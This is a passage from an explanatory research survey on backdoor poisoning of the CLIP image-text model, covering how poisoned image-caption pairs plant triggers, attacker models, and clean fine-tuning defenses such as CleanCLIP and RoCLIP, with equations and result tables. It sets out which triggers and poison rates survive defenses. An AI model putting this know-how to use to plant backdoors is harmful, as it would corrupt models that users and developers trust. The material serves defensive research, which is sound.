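# Clean fine-tuning defenses against backdoors in CLIP, and the attacks built to survive them

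## How a backdoor gets into CLIP and how it is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. OpenAI released it in 2021, and developers use it to classify images, search image collections by description, and build larger models. It learns from image-text pairs collected from the web, which nobody checks by hand. An attacker who puts a small number of doctored pairs on the web can give the model a backdoor, which is a learned link between a certain pattern in an image, called the trigger, and an output the attacker chose. The model produces that output whenever the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.

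A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary images, so ordinary tests don't expose it, and training a replacement from scratch is expensive. Many defenses therefore rely on clean fine-tuning, which is further training of a possibly backdoored model on a small set of pairs believed to be free of poison. Researchers usually test later attacks against CleanCLIP (2023), a defense of this kind. BadCLIP (2024) is an attack that optimizes its trigger to survive it. Since then, researchers have disagreed about whether fine-tuning still works against an attacker who expects it.

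### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. Once both embeddings are scaled to length one, their inner product is their cosine similarity, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction.

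Training proceeds in batches. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N \times N$ combinations of image and caption, of which $N$ are real and $N^2 - N$ are mismatches. The contrastive loss rewards the model for telling the two apart:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_k, v_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
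$$

Here $u_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th image, $v_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th caption, and $\langle u_j, v_k\rangle$ is their cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. In the original training, it started at 0.07 and was then learned. The first sum measures, for each image, the share of the total score that goes to its own caption. The second does the same for each caption and its own image. The loss is small when all these shares are close to one.

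Once trained, CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a banana"), embeds the captions and the image, and assigns the image to the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's. These captions replace the fixed list of labels in an ordinary classifier, so an attacker can change an image's predicted class to "banana" by moving its embedding close enough to that of "a photo of a banana".

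### From a poisoned pair to a learned link

To make a poisoned pair, the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary image and replaces its caption with one that names the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. For example, a photo of a dog with a small noisy square added to it gets the caption "a photo of a banana". The attacker does not change the rest of the dataset.

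The loss does the rest. In its image-to-text half, a training step moves the embedding of image $j$, up to scaling, in the direction

$$
v_j - \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{jk}\,v_k ,
$$

where $p_{jk}$ is the share of the score that image $j$ currently gives to caption $k$. The image moves towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of all the captions in the batch. For a poisoned pair, "its own caption" is a sentence about bananas. Across some hundreds of such pairs the photos show dogs, trucks, kitchens and whatever else the attacker happened to draw, and any tendency to read dogs or kitchens as bananas meets resistance from the many clean pairs with the same content. The trigger meets none. It appears only in poisoned pairs and always beside a banana caption, so the image encoder can lower the loss on all of them by learning one feature, at almost no cost elsewhere.

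Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that the model could also reduce the loss on a poisoned pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which would leave the image encoder unpoisoned. They therefore used many different captions for the target label. Training could in principle move the embeddings of all those captions, but moving the image's embedding is simpler.

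To illustrate the arithmetic, the table gives invented similarities between three captions and one dog photo, with and without the trigger, before and after the model has learned from poisoned pairs.

| Invented scores | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a car" | "a photo of a banana" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning, no trigger | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 | dog |
| Before poisoning, trigger | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 | dog |
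| After poisoning, no trigger | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 | dog |
| After poisoning, trigger | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 | banana |

In a training batch that contains these three captions, the triggered photo is paired with the banana caption, and $\tau = 0.07$. Before poisoning, the model gives the banana caption about 16% of the score, so the image-to-text loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.157 \approx 1.85$. After poisoning, the caption gets about 89% and the loss falls to about 0.12. The untriggered photo's scores do not change, so a user who tests only ordinary images does not notice the backdoor.

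Real models show the same pattern. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) measured how far adding a trigger moved the embeddings of 500 ImageNet images, using the distance $2 - 2\cos$. The average distance between an image and its triggered copy was 0.4 (a cosine similarity of 0.8) in a model trained on clean data and 1.62 (a similarity of about 0.19) in a poisoned model. In the poisoned model, the embeddings of the triggered images formed a cluster separate from the originals. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) expresses the outcome as an inequality in which the triggered image is far more similar to the target caption than the original image is to its true caption.

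Bansal and colleagues report in their appendix that real photographs of bananas stayed among the other clean images, at an average distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones. So the trigger had brought images close to the word "banana" without making them resemble pictures of bananas to the image encoder. BadCLIP later optimized its trigger to bring triggered images closer to real pictures of the target.

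### How little poison it takes

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study such attacks on models that learn from images and text together. Earlier backdoor attacks on ordinary classifiers that left the labels correct had to poison about 1% of the training data on average. No attacker could plausibly plant the millions of images this would require in a dataset of CLIP's size. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3 million captioned web images, and placed a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard in the upper left corner of the poisoned images. With 300 poisoned pairs, 0.01% of the data, the backdoor succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. An easier attack, which aims to misclassify one particular image without a trigger, succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs.

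They also found that a bigger dataset gave little protection. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked about equally well whether the dataset contained 50,000 pairs or 3 million. Larger models were easier to backdoor.

Two years later, Bansal and colleagues reported a much stronger result on the same dataset. Just 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million, or 0.0025%, gave an attack success rate of 95.26%; 300 pairs gave 98.1% and 1,500 gave 99.94%. This fits poorly with the earlier work by Carlini and Terzis, who also tried 75 poisoned pairs. When they put the patch at random positions, as Bansal and colleagues did, it had almost no effect on how similar the triggered images became. Only a patch in a fixed position had a clear effect with so few pairs.

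The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128, while Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024, so Bansal's model received roughly seventeen times as many updates. Bansal and colleagues also filled the patch with random noise instead of a checkerboard. Their poisoned captions were stock phrases like those used in zero-shot classification, whereas Carlini and Terzis deliberately restricted their backdoor to captions already in the dataset. Neither paper separates the effects of these factors. The 95.26% also appears to come from a single trained model, while the earlier experiment averaged over eight. We can safely conclude that a few hundred poisoned pairs in several million can be enough, but the figure of 75 comes from one training recipe.

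### What an attacker controls and what a defender holds

A data-only attacker can insert poisoned image-caption pairs into training data but cannot control training. Carlini and Terzis consider this attacker, which fits how web datasets are built, since anyone can post a captioned image. The natural defender is the party that trains the model and holds the suspect dataset. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), this defender has the mix of clean and poisoned data and two pretrained encoders, but does not know which pairs are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. The defender can try to filter the data or train in a way that limits what the model learns from the poisoned pairs.

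A training-control attacker trains the model with any loss they choose and then publishes it. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes such an attacker, who knows the model's structure and parameters and may be its provider. Users who download the model never see the poisoned data, so they can't filter it. They have only the finished model and perhaps some clean pairs, which makes clean fine-tuning one of the few repairs available. The attacker can also add terms to the loss that make the backdoor harder to remove. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) considers both training-control and data-only attacks, and calls the first "white-box" and the second "black-box".

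Papers do not always pair attackers and defenders in this way. CleanCLIP assumes a data-only attacker, yet it gives the defender only the poisoned model and, in the main experiments, 100,000 clean pairs. The reason is practical, since fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining and does not require the original data. A user can easily end up in this position by downloading a model from an honest developer who unknowingly trained it on poisoned web data.

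### The common test setup and its two numbers

Almost every experiment in this field reports clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) as percentages. CA is accuracy on images without a trigger, usually zero-shot accuracy on the validation images of ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. ASR is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to reduce ASR to nearly zero and lose as little CA as possible. A defense could lower ASR and still leave the model misclassifying triggered images, because ASR doesn't count images assigned to a wrong class other than the target.

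Models trained from scratch on CC3M are weak, with a CA of about 19%, so a defense that works on them might not work on a model people would use. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a second experiment, which became the common setup. They took OpenAI's published CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder (a widely used convolutional network), which had a CA of 59.6%, and fine-tuned it for five epochs on 500,000 pairs from CC3M. A trigger and a caption naming "banana" were added to 1,500 of these pairs (0.3%). ASR rose from 0% to 94.6%, while CA fell only to 58.4%. Liang and colleagues followed the same procedure for BadCLIP but fine-tuned for ten epochs.

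In this setup the attacker tampers with a finished model and reposts it, as only a training-control attacker does. But the loss is the ordinary contrastive loss, so a data-only attacker would get the same result if a victim fine-tuned on the same 500,000 pairs. The poisoning rate is also high, at 0.3%, thirty times the 0.01% of Carlini and Terzis. Results from this setup are therefore better evidence of how hard a backdoor is to remove than of how little poison is needed to plant one. Some papers vary the setup. For example, *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses "umbrella" as its target label.

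### The standard triggers

Most of the triggers come from earlier work on ordinary image classifiers. The CLIP settings below come from Bansal and colleagues and the supplementary material of *BadCLIP* (2024). The last two columns show ASR before any defense, with 1,500 poisoned pairs in each case. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that trigger.

| Trigger | What the attacker does | ASR, trained from scratch on CC3M (Bansal and colleagues) | ASR, common setup (Liang and colleagues) |
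|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Pastes a 16 × 16 patch of random noise at a random position | 99.94% | 96.34% |
| Blended | Mixes the whole image with noise, 80% image to 20% noise | 99.45% | 97.69% |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly, so that its content looks unchanged | 99.17% | – |
| SIG | Adds a faint sine-wave pattern across the whole image | – | 80.38% |
| SSBA | Hides a short text string in the image by steganography, with a different invisible pattern for each image | – | 50.28% |
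| TrojVQA | Puts an optimized 16 × 16 patch in the center and the word "remember" at the start of the caption | – | 98.21% |
| Label-consistent | Patches only images whose captions already mention bananas, and leaves the captions alone | 83.58% | – |

In the other attacks, anyone who inspects a poisoned pair can see that the caption is wrong, as when a dog has a banana caption. The label-consistent attack avoids this mismatch but succeeds somewhat less often. SSBA succeeds on only about half of the images even without a defense, so a low ASR after a defense is less impressive for SSBA than for BadNet.

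ASR also depends on how the model is used. Instead of comparing images with captions, as in zero-shot classification, a user can train a linear probe, a simple classifier on top of the frozen image embeddings. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification and fail under a linear probe, but they left the reason open. In the common setup, Liang and colleagues measured 96.34% ASR for BadNet in zero-shot classification and 0.18% under a probe trained on 50,000 clean ImageNet images. But when Bansal and colleagues put a linear classifier on a model that had learned the same kind of trigger during training from scratch, BadNet still reached 89.81%. A backdoor learned over a full training run may well change the image embeddings more than one added in a few epochs at a low learning rate, though neither paper tests this explanation.

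## CleanCLIP: separating images from captions during clean fine-tuning

CleanCLIP, which was presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2023, adds a self-supervised loss to ordinary clean fine-tuning. This loss trains the model to represent an image or a caption similarly to an altered copy of itself, without comparing images with captions. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that learning about images and captions separately might make the model lose the link between trigger and target label. The defender doesn't need to know either.

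### One training step

Each training step takes a batch of clean image-caption pairs, 64 by default, and makes an altered copy of every image and caption. AutoAugment distorts the images, for example by rotating them or changing their colors. EDA (easy data augmentation) makes small edits to the captions. In their slides, Bansal and colleagues give the example of "A dog wearing sunglasses" becoming "A dog wearing shades".

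The model embeds the originals and the copies. The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ compares the original images with the original captions, exactly as in pretraining. The self-supervised loss compares images with images and captions with captions:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, \tilde{u}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, \tilde{u}_k\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle v_j, \tilde{v}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_j, \tilde{v}_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
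$$

As before, $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the embeddings of the $j$-th image and caption, and a tilde marks the embedding of an altered copy. The image half of the loss is small when each image is much more similar to its own altered copy than to the altered copies of the other 63 images. The text half works the same way for captions.

The step then updates both encoders to reduce a weighted sum:

$$
\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}
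$$

Both weights are 1 by default. To see what the self-supervised part contributes, hold the altered copies fixed and ask where the loss moves image $j$. Up to scaling, the direction is

$$
\tilde{u}_j - \sum_{k=1}^{N} q_{jk}\,\tilde{u}_k ,
$$

where $q_{jk}$ is the share of the score that image $j$ gives to altered image $k$. This has the same form as the contrastive update in the previous section, but with altered images in place of captions. Nothing in it rewards a link between a visual pattern and a word. The update does change the weights of the image encoder, though, and the backdoor depends on those same weights. No clean image contains the trigger, so no example in the batch pushes the model to keep the backdoor while the weights change around it. This account fits the results below, but it isn't a proof that the backdoor must disappear.

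In the main experiments, Bansal and colleagues ran this procedure for ten epochs on 100,000 pairs from CC3M, with an initial learning rate of 0.00001. The model processed one million pairs during fine-tuning, compared with 192 million during its 64 epochs of pretraining.

### Why it takes both losses

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned models with each loss alone and with the sum of the losses. The models were trained from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. Each cell gives CA first and ASR second, in percent.

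| Trigger | No fine-tuning | Contrastive only | Self-supervised only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.06 / 99.94 | 18.49 / 99.8 | 13.05 / 0.9 | 18.10 / 10.46 |
| Blended | 18.33 / 99.45 | 17.83 / 99.0 | 11.09 / 0.5 | 18.14 / 9.8 |
| WaNet | 18.83 / 99.17 | 17.87 / 98.0 | 12.79 / 0.02 | 18.69 / 0.1 |
| Label-consistent | 19.33 / 83.58 | 18.43 / 70.12 | 13.43 / 0.9 | 18.99 / 11.08 |

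Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone leaves the BadNet backdoor almost intact, at 99.8% ASR. The clean pairs contain no triggered images, so the loss never penalizes the model for associating the trigger with bananas. The model also fits this loss well before fine-tuning begins, so the loss does little to push the weights far from their starting values.

The self-supervised loss alone cuts ASR to 0.9%, but CA falls by almost a third, from 19.06% to 13.05%. Bansal and colleagues attribute both drops to the lack of anything that keeps the image and text encoders aligned, which means the model loses its learned matches between images and captions, including the false match between the trigger and banana. The 0.9% is therefore less impressive than it looks, since a model that had lost all these matches would also have a low ASR.

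With both losses, ASR is 10.46% and CA is 18.10%. The self-supervised loss removes most of the backdoor. The contrastive loss preserves nearly all of the accuracy, but adding it makes ASR ten points higher than with the self-supervised loss alone. About one triggered image in ten is still classified as the target label, which may be enough for an attacker who can try several images.

CleanCLIP also works when classification doesn't use captions. For a linear probe on the BadNet model, it reduced ASR from 89.81% to 3.73% and left CA unchanged at about 40%. So CleanCLIP changes the image embeddings themselves, as well as their match with the text.

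In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023), Verma, Bhatt and colleagues repeated the three-way comparison on their own models and reached the same conclusion. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs, tried between 8 and 14 learning rates, and counted a model as clean if its ASR was 5% or less. For a BadNet model trained on CC3M with the contrastive loss, CA rose from 16.00% before cleaning to 16.49% in the best clean version. On a dataset twice as large, it rose from 23.76% to 24.04%.

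These figures are better than the original ones, partly because Verma and colleagues measured ASR after every epoch and chose among the results, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. This matters less for models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, because in the plotted runs ASR fell and CA stayed high as fine-tuning went on, so a defender could keep the final model. Cleaning went much worse when pretraining also included a self-supervised loss, a problem discussed in a later section.

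### Reading the embedding distances

Bansal and colleagues repeated their distance measurement with the Blended trigger after each kind of fine-tuning. The distance is $d = 2 - 2\cos$, so the cosine similarity is $1 - d/2$.

| Model | Average distance between an image and its triggered copy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.40 | 0.800 |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.190 |
| Poisoned, then contrastive loss only | 1.58 | 0.210 |
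| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.715 |
| Poisoned, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.645 |

Bansal and colleagues give a distance of 1.58 in their slides, which agrees with the ASR results that contrastive fine-tuning barely changes how the model treats triggered images. CleanCLIP reduces the distance to 0.57. Mixing noise into a photo degrades it, so the embedding moves by 0.40 even in a model that has never seen poisoned data. The distance above that baseline falls from 1.22 to 0.17, a reduction of 86%.

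The remaining 0.17 could come from a backdoor that survives for a minority of images. Blended has an ASR of 9.8% after CleanCLIP. If that share of the images still moved by 1.62 and the rest moved by 0.40, the average would be about 0.52, which accounts for most of the gap. But a slight shift in every image could equally explain it, and the two cases can't be distinguished from an average. Distance also doesn't measure direction, so an embedding can move away from its original without moving towards "banana". Supervised fine-tuning, discussed below, leaves a larger distance than CleanCLIP but has an ASR of zero for this trigger.

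The appendix also reports that CleanCLIP reduced the average distance between real photos of bananas and the triggered images from 1.5 to 0.5. Bansal and colleagues present this as the two groups moving together. By these averages, a triggered photo of a dog is now about as close to photos of bananas as to its own original. One possible reason is that fine-tuning drew all image embeddings closer together. If so, part of the fall from 1.62 to 0.57 in the distance between triggered images and their originals has nothing to do with the backdoor. The average distance between unrelated clean images would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

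### A backdoor in OpenAI's published model

Bansal and colleagues also tested CleanCLIP in the common setup, against the BadNet backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. They fine-tuned on 250,000 clean pairs with a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the earlier rate. The attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

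The remaining ASR of 17% is clearly worse than the 10.46% in the model trained from scratch, even with two and a half times as much clean data. Bansal and colleagues did not report what the contrastive loss alone would have done to this model, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the improvement came from the self-supervised loss. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *GARD*, where they ran CleanCLIP and plain fine-tuning as baselines for a rival defense, each for ten epochs on 500,000 pairs from CC3M. They used two versions of OpenAI's model, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with ViT-B/32, a transformer encoder. The cells again give CA and ASR for BadNet.

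| Experiment | Image encoder | Before defense | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 58.4 / 94.6 | – | 57 / 17 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 58.94 / 99.47 | 54.78 / 35.55 | 52.74 / 21.95 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 60.03 / 99.92 | 56.42 / 44.09 | 54.91 / 31.46 |

On ResNet-50, plain fine-tuning removes almost two thirds of the attack's success, whereas it removed practically none in the models trained from scratch. A plausible reason is that a link that an already trained model learns during a short round of fine-tuning may be shallower than one learned over 64 epochs, so further fine-tuning may be enough to disturb it. CleanCLIP still does better than plain fine-tuning, but its advantage for BadNet is about 13 points, far below the 89 points in the original comparison, and it lowers CA by another one or two points.

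For other triggers, the self-supervised loss matters more. Wang and colleagues found that Blended on ViT-B/32 had an ASR of 75.71% after plain fine-tuning and 0.12% after CleanCLIP. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang and colleagues report 57.85% and 18.43% for the same trigger. For WaNet, they report 32.45% after plain fine-tuning and 14.24% after CleanCLIP, so the 0.1% in the original experiments doesn't hold for every model.

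Verma and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model loses when CleanCLIP has to bring the ASR down to 5% or less. They poisoned OpenAI's model with 3,000 triggered pairs among six million, using only the contrastive loss, and reached an ASR of 99% with a CA of about 60%. CleanCLIP could meet the 5% standard, but the best model that did so had lost 17% of its accuracy, which puts its CA at roughly 50%. Compared with the 57% CA and 17% ASR of Bansal and colleagues, this suggests that a defender can get a lower ASR but has to give up accuracy.

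None of these attackers designed their triggers with CleanCLIP in mind. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) describes simple structured triggers that CleanCLIP fails to remove, and BadCLIP's optimized trigger also survives it.

### More weight on the self-supervised loss

The natural way to strengthen CleanCLIP is to raise $\lambda_2$. Bansal and colleagues kept $\lambda_1$ at 1 and tried $\lambda_2$ values of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a model with the Blended backdoor. ASR fell with every increase, while CA barely changed. They recommend a higher $\lambda_2$ when clean data is scarce.

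Accuracy must start to fall at some $\lambda_2$ above 8, because CA dropped to 11.09% for the same trigger with the self-supervised loss alone, which is the extreme case where $\lambda_2$ overwhelms $\lambda_1$. The experiment shows only that 8 is still safe for this model and trigger.

For BadNet, raising the weight from 1 to 8 lowered ASR modestly, from 10.46% to 7.7%. The amount of poison seems to matter about as much. At a weight of 8, models trained on CC3M with 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs had ASRs of 2.38%, 3.66% and 7.7%. When Bansal and colleagues kept 1,500 poisoned pairs but cut the training set from 3 million to 500,000, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 24.66%, which a higher weight reduced to 14%. The paper gives the weight behind the 24.66% as 8 when describing the set-up but as 1 when discussing the result. It was probably 1, because the discussion then reports an improvement from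 raising it to 8.

### How much the result depends on the clean data

The table gives ASR after CleanCLIP for different amounts and sources of clean data, all on models trained from scratch on poisoned CC3M. COCO and SBU Captions are both collections of captioned photographs. The last column averages CA over the four triggers.

| Clean data | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet | Average CA |
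|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs from CC3M | 53.00 | 27.52 | 5.9 | 0.16 | 18.5 |
| 50,000 pairs from CC3M | 50.32 | 20.28 | 1.74 | 0.02 | 18.6 |
| 100,000 pairs from CC3M | 10.46 | 11.08 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 18.5 |
| 100,000 pairs from COCO | 29.31 | 5.96 | 0 | 3.79 | 15.1 |
| 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions | 2.5 | 0.04 | 19.74 | 5.4 | 15.1 |

The BadNet backdoor takes by far the most data to remove. Its ASR is still 53% after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs, and using 50,000 barely lowers it. With 10,000 pairs, fine-tuning largely removes the Blended and WaNet backdoors, the two whose triggers spread over the whole image. Bansal and colleagues conclude that backdoors triggered by visible patches are harder to remove from a model than those triggered by faint changes to the whole image, even though people spot the patches more easily.

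The gap may come from the number of updates rather than the number of pairs. If both models trained for the default ten epochs, the one with 10,000 pairs received about 1,600 updates and the one with 100,000 pairs about 16,000. Longer training on the small set might have closed part of the gap, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more pairs from that of more updates.

Small differences in this table are weak evidence. For Blended with 100,000 pairs, this experiment gives an ASR of 7.2%, while the main comparison in the same paper gives 9.8%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The values also fall and then rise across 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pairs. If differences of two or three percentage points are noise, Blended shows no clear dependence on the amount of data. The drop for BadNet from about 50% to about 10% is too large to dismiss as noise.

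Changing the source of the captions has less predictable effects. COCO leaves BadNet at 29.31% and removes Blended entirely, while SBU Captions does nearly the reverse, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which dataset to use. CA also falls by about three points with either one. Bansal and colleagues attribute this drop to the difference between these datasets and the CC3M pairs the model was trained on. But these runs also used a learning rate of 0.0005, fifty times the default, and a weight of 8 for $\lambda_2$. They report no run on CC3M with the same settings, so the higher learning rate could explain some of the drop.

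CleanCLIP did worse when Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with 20,000 ImageNet images instead of 500,000 CC3M pairs. On ViT-B/32, it left BadNet's attack success rate at 99.79%, no better than plain fine-tuning at 99.73%. Blended stayed at 33.40% and SIG at 90.95%. The amount of data, its source and the number of updates all changed, so the failure can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, the result suggests that users with only a modest set of labeled images can't rely on CleanCLIP to remove these backdoors.

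The data used for cleaning must also be free of poisoned pairs. Verma and colleagues put five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 used for cleaning, a tenth of the rate in the original training data. For the model pretrained with the contrastive loss on six million pairs, the cleaned versions that kept their accuracy had an ASR of around 30% to 50%. Five triggered images are evidently enough to keep reinforcing the link between trigger and target that fine-tuning should erase. This weakens the case for taking "clean" pairs from the same web sources as the training set, which a defender would probably like to do.

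### Fine-tuning on labeled images

A user who needs only a classifier for a fixed set of classes can drop the captions. Bansal and colleagues took the image encoder of each poisoned CC3M model and trained it on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images, 50 per class, with the standard classification loss. They trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate used for CleanCLIP. Afterward, ASR was 0% for BadNet, Blended and WaNet, and 0.17% for the label-consistent attack.

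Supervised fine-tuning defeats the attack at least partly by thoroughly changing the encoder. The absence of the word "banana" from the classifier can't be the full explanation, because the linear probe doesn't use captions either and the BadNet backdoor still worked under it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder forgets much of what it learned in pretraining, including the backdoor.

That forgetting is the drawback of supervised fine-tuning. CA rises to about 41%, but this is accuracy on the classes the encoder has just trained on, so it doesn't measure the same ability as the 19% from zero-shot classification. The training no longer involves the text encoder, so nothing keeps the new image embeddings aligned with it. The user gains a good classifier for 1,000 classes but may lose the ability to match an image with any description, which is what made CLIP useful. Bansal and colleagues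 did not test zero-shot accuracy after supervised fine-tuning, so the size of any such loss is unknown.

Supervised fine-tuning also needs many labels. With 5,000 labeled images, ASR was still zero, but CA was only about 13%, lower than the poisoned model's CA without any labeled data. With 10,000, CA was about 22%. A small labeled set is therefore enough to remove the backdoor, but training a useful classifier takes considerably more data. The method suits someone with a fixed task and a good set of labels, but a developer who wants to publish a repaired general-purpose CLIP needs something closer to CleanCLIP.

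### Why the same losses fail on poisoned data

Using the sum of the two losses from the start of training, rather than to remove a backdoor afterward, did not prevent most of the attacks. When Bansal and colleagues trained on the poisoned CC3M data with both losses, BadNet still reached an ASR of 90.72%, Blended 99.16% and WaNet 88.42%. Only the label-consistent attack failed, with an ASR of 0.01%, and they do not explain why.

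The difference is that the clean fine-tuning data has no pairs linking the trigger to "banana", while the poisoned training data has 1,500, and the contrastive half of the loss reinforces that link in every epoch. The self-supervised half does little to prevent this, because the trigger often survives in some form in the altered copy of an image. The model can then bring the two embeddings together by recognizing the trigger in both, which leaves the backdoor intact and may even strengthen it. Bansal and colleagues did not test this last step directly, but it follows from how the loss works.

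The CleanCLIP paper also tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method other researchers had developed for ordinary classifiers, to find the poisoned pairs and make the model unlearn them. OpenAI's clean CLIP scored how well the image and caption matched in every training pair. It had never learned the trigger, so it gave a low score to a triggered dog image with a banana caption. The 10,000 lowest-scoring pairs were marked as suspect. The model then trained normally on all other pairs, with an extra loss term that pushed the similarity within each suspect pair towards zero.

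The search found 64.66% of the BadNet pairs and 54.26% of the Blended pairs, but the attack success rate still ended above 99% for both. It missed about 530 BadNet pairs, far more than the 75 that were enough to plant a backdoor in the same authors' other tests. In the label-consistent attack, the captions match the images, so the search found only three of the 1,500 poisoned pairs.

During training, the similarity between image and caption rises much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. In a set of 1.5 million pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, Bansal and colleagues flagged the 5,000 pairs with the highest similarity after eight epochs. This caught 368 poisoned pairs for the Blended attack and 168 for WaNet, leaving ASRs of 98.53% and 99.35%. In related tests, the best epoch for flagging pairs depended on how many were poisoned, which the developer wouldn't know.

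## RoCLIP and SafeCLIP: training safely on data that may be poisoned

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both come from a group at the University of California, Los Angeles. Unlike the methods that Bansal and colleagues tried on poisoned training data, both defenses interrupt the comparison of triggered images with their false captions. RoCLIP periodically gives every image a new caption. SafeCLIP compares images with captions only in pairs it judges safe, and trains on the images and captions of the other pairs separately.

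Both methods need the suspect dataset and control over the training run, but they don't need any image-caption pairs known to be clean. A developer who trains CLIP on web data can therefore use them, but someone who has bought or downloaded a finished model can't.

### How RoCLIP replaces captions

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which keeps a pool of caption embeddings equal to 2% of the dataset, or 20,000 captions for a million pairs. The pool starts with random captions. After each batch, RoCLIP adds that batch's captions and removes the oldest ones.

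Every training step first alters the images and captions. It crops, flips, recolors or blurs the images, and it edits the captions with EDA, the same method CleanCLIP uses. In every third epoch, RoCLIP then ignores each image's own caption and looks for the most similar one in the pool $\mathcal{P}$:

$$
\hat{v}_j = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{P}} \langle \tilde{u}_j, c \rangle
$$

Here $\tilde{u}_j$ is the embedding of the altered image and $c$ is the embedding of a caption in the pool. The contrastive loss stays the same except that $\hat{v}_j$ replaces the embedding of the image's own caption, so training moves the embedding of image $j$ towards $\hat{v}_j$. If a triggered photo of a dog is most similar to a caption about dogs, this step works against the backdoor.

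In the other two of every three epochs, the model trains on the original pairs, including the poisoned ones. Re-matching is unreliable while the model is still poorly trained, and a model trained only on re-matched captions would lose accuracy. Yang and colleagues call the interval between re-matching epochs $K$, so the default is $K = 3$. A smaller $K$ gives more protection but lowers accuracy.

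The defense depends on a poisoned image not yet being close to the target's captions when RoCLIP re-matches images with captions. Early in training, dog images and dog captions quickly move together because thousands of clean pairs push the model in roughly the same direction. There is no such set of clean pairs to pull a dog image toward a banana caption. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on data that contained 15 poisoned images of a deer with captions about trucks. RoCLIP matched most clean images with captions from the right category, but it matched the poisoned deer images mostly with captions about something other than trucks.

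This seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found that similarity rises much faster in poisoned pairs than in clean ones. Both findings may hold, because Bansal and colleagues measured backdoored pairs after eight epochs, whereas RoCLIP relies on the first few. In their later work on SafeCLIP, Yang and colleagues report that after a single epoch of ordinary training, poisoned and clean pairs can no longer be told apart by similarity. Poisoned pairs probably start with lower similarity than clean pairs, reach the same level within about an epoch and then exceed it. If so, RoCLIP has little time to work, since with $K = 3$ the first re-matching comes only after two epochs on the original pairs.

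### RoCLIP's results and their cost

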